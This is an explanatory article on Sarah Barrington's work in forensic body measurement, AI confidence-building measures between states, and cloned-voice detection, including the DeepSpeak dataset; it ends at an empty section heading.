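# Sarah Barrington on deepfake detection and confidence-building measures for AI

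## From engineering to digital forensics: measuring people in photographs, 2021 to 2023

Sarah Barrington is an AI researcher and PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. She works in digital forensics, the examination of digital files as evidence, and studies how to tell real photographs, videos and voices from AI-generated ones. Her published work, most of it co-authored, includes research on measuring people in photographs, software that detects cloned voices, and experiments on human listeners. She was also a student facilitator at a 2023 workshop on reducing the risk that AI leads states into conflict.

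Barrington trained as a general engineer at Cambridge. She told the engineering magazine Ingenia, in *Q&A*, that a summer internship at McLaren Applied turned into a job that lasted a few years. Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Barrington* lists her role at McLaren as machine learning engineer and data scientist. After working at two start-ups and a London consultancy, she won what her website calls the Elsevier US-UK Fulbright award for data analytics. It took her to Berkeley's School of Information for a master's degree and then a doctorate under Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specialises in image forensics. Farid left for Dartmouth College in 2026 after seven years at Berkeley, according to his Dartmouth faculty page, *Professor Hany Farid*. In late August 2026, Redwood City Pulse's *It's always kind of an arms race* still placed Barrington at Berkeley with Farid as her adviser.

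Barrington's staff profile at GetReal, the deepfake-detection company that Farid co-founded, lists her as a research scientist. She has worked with Farid since the company began. Both therefore stand to gain commercially when demand for detection grows.

Much of digital forensics is authentication, which Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) define in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* as substantiating that data accurately represents what it purports to be. An examiner inspects the file's format and metadata, then searches the picture for inconsistent shadows, objects at the wrong scale or uneven traces of compression. A few terms recur in Barrington's later work in this field. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to pass for a real one, often of a real person. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular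 person's voice from a sample of it. Passive detection means judging whether a recording is real from the recording alone, without any mark placed in it beforehand. Provenance is a record, attached to a file, of its origin and edits. A watermark is a signal that a generator embeds in its output so that software can later recognise it.

Forensic examiners also measure things in pictures that nobody suspects are fake. This practice, called photogrammetry, was the subject of Barrington's first forensic study with Farid.

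### Height as evidence

In 2008 a store clerk in Texas told police that an armed robber was about 167 cm tall, then picked George Powell III out of a lineup. Powell is 190 cm tall. According to Thakkar and Farid (2021), in *On the Feasibility of 3D Model-Based Forensic Height and Weight Estimation*, a former police officer testified as an expert that the surveillance video showed a man at least 185 cm tall, and Powell received a 28-year prison sentence. Powell's family later hired two experts, who also measured the robber on video. One estimated his height at 171 cm and the other at between 167 and 176 cm. The original expert then lowered the first estimate to between 178 and 185 cm.

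A friend of Powell's complained to the state's forensic regulator in February 2014, and the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2016) reported on the height analysis. The commission cannot overturn a conviction, as The Marshall Project's *Was the Robber 6 Foot 3 or 5 Foot 6* (2016) pointed out. The Berkeley papers attribute the end of Powell's conviction partly to the conflicting measurements, but the press coverage gives another reason. KTEM News' *Local Man Featured in Netflix Crime Series Bonds Out of Jail* reports that a judge backed a retrial in January 2019 on grounds other than the forensics, after a cellmate recanted his testimony. According to the Star-Telegram's *Court mandate moves Texas man convicted of robbery closer to release*, the appeals court found that a prosecutor had failed to disclose an informant's deal. The case is a good example of how far experts can disagree about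 one man's height, but a weaker example of a court correcting that kind of error.

Such measurements are attractive because they could easily rule people out of an inquiry. Barrington and Farid (2023), in *A comparative analysis of human and AI performance in forensic estimation*, calculate that a weight estimate accurate to within 5% would eliminate about 90% of American men. They also cite the National Registry of Exonerations, which found that flawed forensic techniques contributed to almost a quarter of US wrongful convictions between 1989 and 2019.

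### From pixels to centimetres and kilograms

In a single photograph, a short person near the camera can fill the same pixels as a tall person further away, so software needs another source of scale to estimate a person's size. The older solution is to use a reference object, such as a door frame of known height. The Berkeley group wanted a method for photographs that contain no such object.

Neerja Thakkar and Farid built the first version in 2021, before Barrington joined the project. The software marks the joints and facial landmarks in the picture as two-dimensional points. It then adjusts the pose and proportions of a 3D body model until the model's joints, projected onto the picture, land as close as possible to those points. The resulting model has a plausible posture, but its size is unreliable. To correct the size, the method uses the distance between the eyes, which varies little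 among adults and averages 6.17 cm for women and 6.40 cm for men. The software scales the whole model until its eyes are that far apart, then stands it upright and measures its height from the top of the head to the soles of the feet. The 2023 study estimates weight by multiplying the model's volume by 1,023 kg per cubic metre for everybody, a density that corresponds to 34% body fat.

The weak point is the variation in eye distance, which has a standard deviation among men of 0.34 cm, or about 5% of the average. A man of average height whose eyes sit one standard deviation further apart than usual would come out roughly 9 cm too short even if the software modelled his posture perfectly. The error in weight is larger because volume grows with the cube of length, so a model that is 5% too tall is about 16% too heavy.

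Thakkar and Farid separated this problem from posture by running the method on 1,584 computer-generated images of bodies whose true height they knew. The body model's built-in scale was off by 18.3% on average. When they aligned each fitted model with the true body, which no investigator could do, the average error for people standing normally fell to 2.5%, and to 0.5% when the camera faced them directly. Scaling by each body's own eye distance gave an error of 5.5%, but police would have that measurement only if they already had a suspect to measure. Posture and camera angle increased the error. With eye-distance scaling, it was 26% for a body in mid-action that faced a camera 54 degrees above it.

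The method did even worse on real photographs: in 869 pictures of celebrities, its height estimates were off by an average of 6.4 cm for standing women and 7.1 cm for standing men. Guessing the national average for the person's sex would be off by 5.6 cm. The worst error for a standing person was 25.2 cm, more than the gap between Powell and the clerk's first description. Errors grew for people far from average height, probably because taller people have wider-set eyes. Weight estimates were no better than guessing, because the method used only the skeleton and not the outline of the body.

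In *The Reliability of Forensic Body-Shape Identification* (2022), Thakkar, Pavlakos and Farid added body shape to the fitting and improved on this, but still called the task "challenging" from a single image. An outside summary in *Recognizing People by Body Shape Using Deep Networks of Images and Words* (2023) describes the resulting weight estimates as poor for people well above or below average size.

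### The 2023 comparison

When Barrington joined the work, the group's earlier papers had tested the software against true measurements and a simple guess, but nobody in the group had compared it with the people who testify in court. Barrington (2023) says that she and Farid spent over a year on the study. The software kept failing on certain photographs, and she suspected a bug in her code. She says in her GetReal profile that Farid persuaded her the failures were a finding about 3D methods, which struggle with some body poses.

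They photographed 58 people from the Berkeley campus, 33 women and 25 men, and measured their height and weight. Each person posed in a studio fourteen times without a reference object and once beside a stool, then five times in a narrow corridor under a ceiling-mounted camera to resemble security footage, for a total of 1,160 images. The software was the group's 2022 system, which used the average eye distance for the person's sex.

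Ten certified photogrammetrists in the United States each received five corridor images and a diagram of the scene with two real measurements. One declined to estimate weight. For the lay comparison, Barrington and Farid recruited 325 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them only the photographs. They excluded everyone who failed a hidden attention check or did not finish, which left 236.

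The study scores lay people's guesses in two ways. The individual score is the median of people's errors. The crowd score is the error of the median guess for a photograph, based on about 22 people on average. If one person guesses 10 cm too high and another 10 cm too low, the individual error is 10 cm and the crowd's error is zero. The study also includes a baseline that gives every man and woman the US average for their sex.

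The software's median height error was 4.4%, or about 8 cm for a man of average height. The baseline's median errors were 4.2 cm for height and 17.5 kg for weight. On the corridor photographs that every group had judged (50 for height, 44 for weight), the groups compared as follows.

| Estimator | What it had besides the photograph | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with 3D model | Average eye distance for the person's sex | No more accurate than any other group | Less accurate than the crowd, more accurate than the baseline |
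| Certified experts | Two measurements of the corridor | Less accurate than the crowd and the baseline | No more accurate than lay people, more accurate than the baseline |
| Individual lay people | Nothing | No more accurate than the baseline | More accurate than the baseline |
| Lay crowd | Nothing | No more accurate than the baseline | More accurate than the AI and the baseline |
| Baseline | The person's sex and US averages | More accurate than the experts | Least accurate of all |

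Barrington and Farid's summary is that two dozen non-experts outperform both the AI and the experts. The tests they describe support the claim that the crowd beats the experts on height and the AI on weight. On height, though, the crowd had no statistically significant advantage over a guess made without a photograph.

With an error of 4.4%, the software would place a man of 183 cm between 175 and 191 cm. Barrington and Farid say that this range captures a quarter of American men, but by the figures in their own paper (a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7.4 cm) the share is about 48%, so the case against the software is stronger than they made it. The 4.4% is also a median, so half of all estimates are off by more. An investigator who started from an estimate of 183 cm and ruled out everyone more than 8 cm away would keep nearly half the men in the country on the list, and would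 still rule out the actual robber about half the time. A wider margin would make that mistake less likely but would exclude hardly anyone.

This is good evidence against presenting such an estimate in court as if it were a measurement. It is also fairly credible, since the software that performed badly was the group's own. Some of the comparisons are weaker. Everyone beat the baseline on weight, but this is weaker evidence of their skill than it seems, because the baseline was a poor match for the volunteers. They were mostly students and weighed about 20% less than the national average. The women averaged 60.9 kg, while the baseline assigned every woman 78.7 kg, about 18 kg too high on average. If the baseline had used the sample's own averages, its median error would have been nearer 8 kg, assuming a normal distribution.

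The baseline's success on height also needs careful interpretation. Its typical error is small, but it would give Powell and a 167 cm robber exactly the same height, so it can't help tell two men apart. A crowd would also score well if its guesses clustered around the average. Typical error is a reasonable test of a measuring instrument, but a court also needs to know whether the tool ranks a tall man above a short one, and by how much.

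Ten experts with five images each is a small sample, and the experts had less to work with than examiners can have in casework. Geradts and colleagues describe examiners returning to the scene to take reference measurements or scan it with a laser, whereas these experts had a diagram and two lengths. Barrington and Farid found similar errors for women and men, but their volunteers were not diverse enough to test for racial bias. They tested one AI system, and relied on another group's finding that rival systems were no better when they suggested that accurate estimates "may be out of reach of current AI systems."

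### Better body models, the same missing scale

Body modelling has improved considerably since then. *SAM 3D Body* (2026) roughly halved the error in joint positions on images of ambiguous scale, compared with two earlier systems. The closest advance on weight is *Digital Scale* (2025), in which Manichand, Deuber and colleagues trained a network on 84,963 smartphone photographs of 25,353 people from a weight-loss programme. The network estimates body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) with an average error of 7.9% on people from the same programme and 13% on an unfamiliar set of photographs. An investigator would still need the person's height to convert this estimate to kilograms.

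*A Non-Contacted Height Measurement Method in Two-Dimensional Space* reports average height errors of only 1.9 to 2.6 cm across four postures. The errors were larger for people kneeling or standing side-on. None of these figures comes from Barrington and Farid's photographs, so they do not show how well a current system would perform in that corridor.

The lack of scale in a photograph is still a problem. *DuoMo* (2026) shows that bodies of different heights, at different distances, can all fit one picture perfectly, and its results improve by 10% when the software receives the person's true height. In *MetricPose*, Zhu, Modi and colleagues (2026) simulated a small figure five metres from the camera and found that SAM 3D Body misjudged its distance by more than four metres. The software can mistake a child for an adult further away. With readings from a depth sensor, their own system cut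 that error to about 7 cm. In other tests, it reduced the error in joint positions by 31% when given the ground's position relative to the camera, and by 12% from the photograph alone.

Investigators can measure the height of a fixed security camera, so the ground-based method is at least feasible for them. Thakkar and Farid had tried a similar method in 2021 on a single photograph of a man standing near a roof beam of known height. They estimated his height at 178.6 cm using classical photogrammetry, and at 179.9 cm after using the 3D model to correct for his slightly bent knees. His true height was 180 cm.

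## The workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, 2023, and what followed

In January 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted a workshop on AI and conflict between states for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), came out that August. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, often voluntary, that makes rival states more predictable to each other and so lowers the risk of accidental conflict.

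Barrington describes herself as a "selected student facilitator" for the workshop. She is also one of the proceedings' 23 authors, ten of whom worked for AI companies. Sarah Shoker of OpenAI and Andrew Reddie of Berkeley are listed first, in order of contribution, and the other 21 follow alphabetically, which puts Barrington third. A contribution could mean sharing ideas at the workshop, writing, or commenting on drafts, and Shoker is the only author credited specifically with writing in the authorship note. Nobody can therefore credit a particular passage or proposal to Barrington alone.

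### Why voluntary steps instead of a treaty

Confidence-building measures date from the Cold War. Ioana Puscas begins their modern history with the hotline of 1963 in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that has the same title as the proceedings. The hotline was a direct telegraph link between the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union, who used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two countries agreed to restrict some military activities in international waters and to notify each other of naval exercises. Three years later, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which provided for voluntary notice and observation of major military activities. These steps made it easier to tell an exercise from an attack, though none of them reduced any country's arsenal.

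Shoker and colleagues wanted to do something similar for foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. They borrowed three kinds of danger from earlier work by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. An AI system may malfunction and cause an accident. Leaders or operators may use a system inappropriately and intensify a crisis. Uncertainty about how algorithms behave may also make it hard for a state to signal its intentions, leading to a conflict that nobody intended.

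In their view, treaties are poorly suited to this technology. The UN's talks on conventional weapons cover things the negotiators have identified as weapons, and a text generator is not obviously one, even if it influences a war. Developers also often learn what a model can do only when they test it after training, so a fixed list of forbidden capabilities could soon be out of date. Two states can agree on a voluntary measure without waiting for everyone else, and can make it more specific as they learn more. A government that would not stake its credibility on a treaty may still accept a voluntary measure, and one that works can later become a formal rule.

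The drawback is that states can drop such measures just as easily. Puscas notes that states met with stern political reactions when they suddenly abandoned long-standing practices, such as reporting on their nuclear activities. But few states regularly fill in the voluntary declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. Some lack trained staff, though Puscas describes unwillingness as the bigger and more persistent problem.

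Shoker and colleagues also argue that safety research is separate from research that makes models more capable, so rivals could share their safety research and keep the rest to themselves. This is plausible for a method of labelling AI-generated images but less convincing for safety testing. As they point out, testers of foundation models are often looking for unknown capabilities, so a government that shares its test results may reveal to a rival what its best model can do.

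### Deepfakes in a crisis

Deepfakes matter here because a government in a crisis has to decide which messages to believe. In March 2022 a deepfake video circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine appeared to tell soldiers to surrender to Russia. Shoker and colleagues expected two developments to make such deceptions more persuasive. One was the interactive deepfake, which can hold a conversation and pause when the other person speaks. The other was a series of fakes, released between real events over time, that together build a believable false history.

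The Zelenskyy video is good evidence that somebody will attempt this kind of deception in wartime, but weaker evidence for the larger fear that a state might escalate a conflict because of a fake, since the video was addressed to Ukraine's own soldiers. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, explaining that they use examples from related technologies because many of the risks from foundation models were still unconfirmed.

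Even when a message or an action is real, a rival may not know whether a person or a machine was responsible for it. The proceedings illustrate this with the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew kept to that identification after the system corrected it. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but trusted Aegis more and did not speak up.

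### The proposed measures and their limits

The abstract of the proceedings lists six measures. The introduction lists seven, because it counts red teaming and table-top exercises separately.

A crisis hotline lets one government ask another whether a video is genuine, or whether a commander or a malfunctioning system ordered an attack. Governments can also use it to explain in advance which actions they would treat as unacceptable. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage that would encourage reckless American behaviour, while another pointed to officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake. Shoker and colleagues conclude that hotlines may work only between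 states that already agree on the risks and on the value of avoiding escalation.

**Incident sharing.** Airlines and hospitals share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid similar ones. The workshop's participants proposed a similar database for security incidents that foundation models cause. Public databases of AI incidents already existed, but they relied mostly on journalism. The participants could not settle whether an incident meant a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, a large campaign of misuse, such as mass disinformation, or something else. They also left open why anyone would report truthfully, and how to check reports without exposing trade secrets or users' private data.

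**System cards** describe what an AI system is for, where it fails and what its testers found. A developer can publish one without giving anyone access to the model, but this is also the main weakness of system cards, because outsiders have no good way to verify the claims. The problem is worse between adversaries, because a state may want to exaggerate or hide its model's abilities. Cards also often describe the base model, while the public uses a version with further training and safeguards. Many are posted on code-sharing websites that policymakers rarely visit, in language they may not understand.

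**Provenance and watermarks.** C2PA, the industry coalition that sets the main provenance standard, distinguishes "hard" from "soft" bindings. A hard binding uses cryptography. Software computes a fingerprint from the file's contents and stores it in a signed record, which can also state which AI model made the file and what edits followed. If someone later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. A watermark is a soft binding, which is easier to defeat. Paraphrasing can remove it from text, and ordinary JPEG compression removes some image watermarks. An attacker can also add a watermark to authentic material to make it look AI-generated.

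A watermark would have exposed the Zelenskyy video only if its makers had used a tool that adds one and had left it in place. Provenance is more useful for confirming genuine messages. A government that signs all its broadcasts gives viewers a reason to doubt an unsigned one, and Shoker and colleagues point out that states can commit to such tools unilaterally. They add that some may be reluctant or unable to do so, because states often prefer methods that are hard to trace back to them, companies may worry about putting off customers, and small developers may lack the money. A leaked phone call or a clip from a stranger's phone will usually carry no signature, so an investigator needs passive detection, the subject of Barrington's own research.

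In collaborative red teaming, participants try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. Testing a language model takes little technical background, so diplomats and officials could take part and see the risks for themselves. NATO's cyber defence centre already ran a similar exercise for network security, which more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. Most came from friendly states, however, and rivals would have more reason to hold back what they know.

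In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imagined emergency and learn how the others would respond. Competing states could begin with informal meetings between academics or former officials. Shoker and colleagues admit that even a simulation can be difficult to organise between states with little trust in each other, although those states need the practice most.

**Dataset and evaluation sharing.** AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. They could pool the questions they use to train and test these refusals, which would help small companies that cannot afford a large panel of experts. Arms-export law restricts some of the relevant scientific information, so many companies test only with information the law does not restrict. Refusals also cover only dangers somebody has already identified, so they would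 not stop a model from suggesting an unknown compound.

### Who would run them, and why states would join

In their conclusion, Shoker and colleagues name three obstacles. First, policymakers know less about AI than the people who build it, and diplomats who do not know what AI their own country has can hardly reassure another country about it. Second, no organisation has the job of coordinating the measures. An incident database, for example, needs money, staff and a third party that everyone trusts. Two of the workshop's groups independently brought up the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the proceedings call potentially problematic. Third, it was unclear what states would gain. Participants suggested rewarding cooperative countries with access to testing facilities and shared data, but the United States and China already have plenty of data.

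All the named authors worked for companies, universities or research organisations, so the proceedings give little indication of what governments would accept. Puscas asked governments at a UNIDIR meeting in late May 2024, where delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored a list of proposals from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and for likely impact. These are some of the average scores.

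| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on high-risk uses of AI and principles for them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Start a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

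Puscas warns that the scores reflect the views of the participating states, not the whole UN membership, so small differences mean little. But the overall pattern is relevant to two of the obstacles from the workshop. Delegates most readily accepted a national strategy, which each country can write alone. They expected the most from shared principles on high-risk uses but were less willing to accept them, probably because they would involve a political commitment. New institutions were the least popular, partly because delegates feared duplicated work and small countries lack the staff for more meetings. This makes the coordination problem harder to solve than the 2023 proposals for new offices and international bodies might suggest.

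The two projects also proposed different measures. Much of the Berkeley list consists of tools that AI companies were already developing, such as system cards and watermarks. UNIDIR's list has neither of these, but includes legal reviews of weapons and a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which are matters for governments. Both lists include exchanges about testing and emphasize direct communication before or during a crisis.

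### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026 China and the United States began to discuss AI as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called this their first dialogue on the subject under that arrangement. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel combines two of the workshop's proposals, the hotline and incident sharing. Many others had also called for such links, so the agreement is not evidence that the workshop influenced it.

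*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which use different names for the technology. The White House version refers to "SI incidents", after Donald Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese version to "AI incidents". Differences over terminology need not prevent cooperation. Participants at UNIDIR's workshop noted that states had developed CBMs for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. An emergency channel requires more agreement, however, because both sides have to recognise the same event as worth a call.

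A week before the next round of talks, on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest form of evaluation sharing, covering methods but not necessarily results. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported his statement, also describes Trump as reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, questions the workshop had also left open three years earlier.

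The balloon episode suggests that another test for the new channel is whether the Chinese military will answer calls. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but the Chinese statement gave few details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By the standards of CBMs, that is not necessarily a failure, since an informal arrangement can still be useful if both sides practise using it.

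Trump and Xi still disagreed about rules at the Shenzhen summit in November, with Trump opposing global regulation of AI and Xi calling for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in decisions that use military AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Puscas would class such a promise as a constraint, a kind of CBM that states have more often accepted in bilateral or regional deals than at the UN. Either country would find it hard to verify the other's compliance from outside. Human involvement also does not guarantee good judgment. People were in charge when the Vincennes fired, and the officer who had correctly identified the airliner deferred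 to the machine.

### Company practice and domestic law

Several of the measures were already company practice when the proceedings appeared. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 and released some of its evaluation software. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had agreed to let the public test their models at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, and AI companies had made commitments to the White House on provenance and watermarks for images and audio. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. Having a competitor run the tests solves part of the verification problem, but a foreign government still learns nothing from them about models that an army uses in secret.

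Some governments have since turned parts of the list into domestic law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines such incidents for one jurisdiction, while the workshop could not settle on a definition. But the incident reports go to Californian officials, not to a rival power. Chinese rules that took effect the same month require AI services to label generated content, including with a hidden label in the file's metadata. Metadata is easy to remove, and someone who clones a voice to deceive people would want to remove it.

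## Software that detects cloned voices, 2023 to 2026

In *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), Barrington, Barua, Gautham Koorma and Farid, all at Berkeley, compared three ways of detecting cloned voices passively, from the sound alone.

Voice clones had improved quickly by 2023. In a recurring contest for software that makes one speaker sound like another, listeners judged that 70% of the best system's samples came from the target speaker in 2016, and nearly all of them in 2020. By 2023, cheap commercial services could clone a voice from a few minutes of recordings or less. News outlets had reported fake kidnapping calls, and a journalist had used a clone to get past a bank's voice check.

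### Three ways to describe a voice

Each method first reduces a clip to a list of numbers, called features. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which features are typical of real speech and which are typical of synthetic speech.

The simplest features are six hand-made measures of pauses and loudness, which an expert could explain to a jury. Four describe pauses (their share of the clip, number, average length and variation in length), and two describe the average loudness and how quickly it changes. Barrington and colleagues had noticed that synthetic speech paused less and kept a more even volume. They counted any stretch of 100 audio samples, about six thousandths of a second, as a pause if its average loudness stayed below 0.5% of the maximum. Pauses filled 27% of the average real clip and 14% of the average synthetic one.

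Spectral features describe how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. A free program called openSMILE produces 6,373 of them for any clip, and an automatic selection step kept the 20 most useful.

For the third set, the group used TitaNet, a neural network that Nvidia had trained to recognise speakers. TitaNet turns a clip into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers that represents the clip. These "learned" features are much harder to explain, because no single number corresponds to anything a listener could identify.

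The group deliberately chose simple classifiers. One was logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The other was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The group trained both on 60% of the clips, tuned them on another 20%, and tested them on the last 20%.

### What the 2023 tests found

The single-speaker tests used 13,100 recordings of Linda Johnson reading from non-fiction books. The fakes of her voice came from two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Uberduck, and from WaveFake, a research dataset covering seven synthesis methods. For the multi-speaker test, the real voices came from TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 462 Americans reading short sentences. Barrington and colleagues had ElevenLabs read the same sentences in nine stock voices and in cloned voices of Joe Biden and Barack Obama.

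They report the results mainly as equal error rates (EERs). A detector's EER is its error rate at the setting where it misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real recordings. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. These are the rates for logistic regression.

| Test | Learned features | Spectral features | Pauses and loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker, ElevenLabs | 0.0% | 0.5% | 24.9% |
| One speaker, Uberduck | 0.1% | 1.1% | 47.2% |
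| One speaker, WaveFake | 3.3% | 19.7% | 48.5% |
| One speaker, all three sources | 3.6% | 15.9% | 42.1% |
| One speaker, all three, after laundering | 13.2% | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Many speakers, ElevenLabs | 0.0% | 3.0% | 13.1% |

The learned features did best in every row. The random forest halved the error of the spectral features on all three sources, to 7.9%, but did not improve the learned features. The pause and loudness measures were almost useless against Uberduck and WaveFake. Their lowest error, 13.1%, came in the multi-speaker test, but the group had designed them on that same collection of clips, so the figure probably understates their error on other clips.

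Laundering means adding noise to a recording or re-compressing it, which can hide the traces that a detector relies on. The group left a quarter of the clips unchanged, added noise to a quarter, compressed a quarter and did both to the rest. Across the single-speaker tests, the equal error rate for learned features rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points with logistic regression and 6.9 with the random forest. This was a fairly gentle test, since the average includes the unchanged clips and some of the added noise was too faint to hear. None of the settings imitated a telephone line, although phone scams were one of the group's main reasons for studying audio without video.

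ElevenLabs had just released its own detector, so the group tried it on 50 real and 50 ElevenLabs clips, all laundered. It made no mistakes, while the group's detector averaged 95.8% on laundered ElevenLabs clips. However, the company's detector failed to recognise fakes from Uberduck and WaveFake. Barrington and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage of their own approach, but they had trained their classifier on examples from both. The comparison therefore shows that one detector can cover several known sources, but provides little evidence of how well it would detect fakes from a source missing from its training data.

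### What a 3.6% error rate means in practice

How useful a detector with an EER of 3.6% is depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a phone company screens a million calls, and one in 1,000 uses a cloned voice. The detector would catch 964 of the 1,000 fakes, but it would also flag 3.6% of the 999,000 real calls. That is about 36,000 false alarms, or 37 for every true one. At the 13.2% error rate after laundering, it would catch 868 fakes and raise about 132,000 false alarms.

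The EER describes only one of many possible settings, so the company could choose a stricter one that flags fewer real calls but misses more fakes. For even half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about one real call in 1,000.

An alarm from the same detector is more reliable for an examiner who receives a single disputed recording. If half of such recordings are fake, the alarm is correct 96% of the time. The software could therefore be useful in a forensic laboratory, provided that its error rate holds for the recordings examined there, and still be a nuisance on a phone network.

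### Whether the 2023 results generalise

Barrington and colleagues concluded from the multi-speaker test that their features "seem to capture synthesis artifacts regardless of identity." They also thought detectors could generalise to new synthesis methods with some loss of accuracy. Their experiments do not test this, because the fakes in every test came from the same sources as the training fakes.

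The paper's design suggests a different problem with the first claim, though the group did not measure it. The multi-speaker test compared 11 synthetic voices with hundreds of human ones, and the paper does not mention keeping any voice out of training. TitaNet is designed to tell speakers apart, so a classifier could have scored well just by learning to recognise those 11 voices. This is less of a concern in the single-speaker tests, where the real and fake clips were meant to be the same woman, but each commercial service supplied only one clone of her.

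The group's literature review cites a study in which a leading detector had an equal error rate of 3.2% on a standard laboratory dataset but 33.9% on recordings of public figures collected online.

In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) retrained the TitaNet method on the 2023 multi-speaker clips and tested it on a new collection of voices. The version with logistic regression caught 97% of the clones but labelled 90% of the real voices as fake. The random forest version caught 64% of the clones and labelled 46% of the real voices as fake. Averaged over real and fake clips, their accuracies were about 54% and 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

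New synthesis engines cannot explain all of these errors, because so many of them were real voices classified as fake. One plausible reason is that the classifier had learned the sound of TIMIT's recordings rather than of human speech in general, and the new recordings came from ordinary webcams in people's homes. A different classification threshold might have recovered some of the accuracy. Even so, the result is strong evidence against using the 2023 detector on unfamiliar recordings without retraining it.

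### DeepSpeak

Barrington and Farid built the new collection, DeepSpeak, with Maty Bohacek of Stanford. In *Releasing The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington says they were tired of poor-quality datasets made without consent and decided to make their own. Many earlier collections used internet footage, often of celebrities who had never agreed to appear.

The group recruited 500 US residents online, all native English speakers, and paid them $7 each, according to *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2024), an early version of the paper with full technical details. The participants agreed to have their recordings released in a public dataset for deepfake detection research. They recorded themselves through a web page, using their own cameras and microphones. Each read two passages for voice cloning, about 30 seconds long on average, then ten sentences that everybody read and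 ten random ones. They also answered ten questions in their own words and did simple actions, such as waving a hand in front of their face.

The finished dataset has about 100 hours of video, half of it fake. Version 1.0 was released in August 2024 with 220 people, and version 1.1 corrected minor errors. Version 2.0 followed in 2025 with 280 new people and different video generators.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
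|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs, PlayAI, Speechify |
| Face swaps (another person's face) | FaceFusion, in three variants | INSwapper and SimSwap, each in two variants |
| Lip-syncs (new mouth movements to match other audio) | Wav2Lip, VideoRetalking | Diff2Lip, LatentSync |
| Avatars (a still photograph brought to life) | None | LivePortrait, HelloMeme, Memo |

The group paired people who already looked alike to make the face swaps more convincing. DeepSpeak is mainly a video dataset, because only some of the lip-syncs and avatars use cloned voices and the other fakes keep real speech. It covers only English, and its video generators are all open-source. Each clip is either wholly real or wholly fake, so researchers cannot use it to test a detector on a genuine speech in which someone has changed a few words.

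Retraining on DeepSpeak raised the accuracy of the TitaNet method with logistic regression to 91% on real voices and 89% on clones. The best detector, AASIST, which works on the raw sound wave, reached 98.8% on both. Before retraining, AASIST had reached only about 60%, so it too had failed on unfamiliar recordings.

### What other researchers found with it

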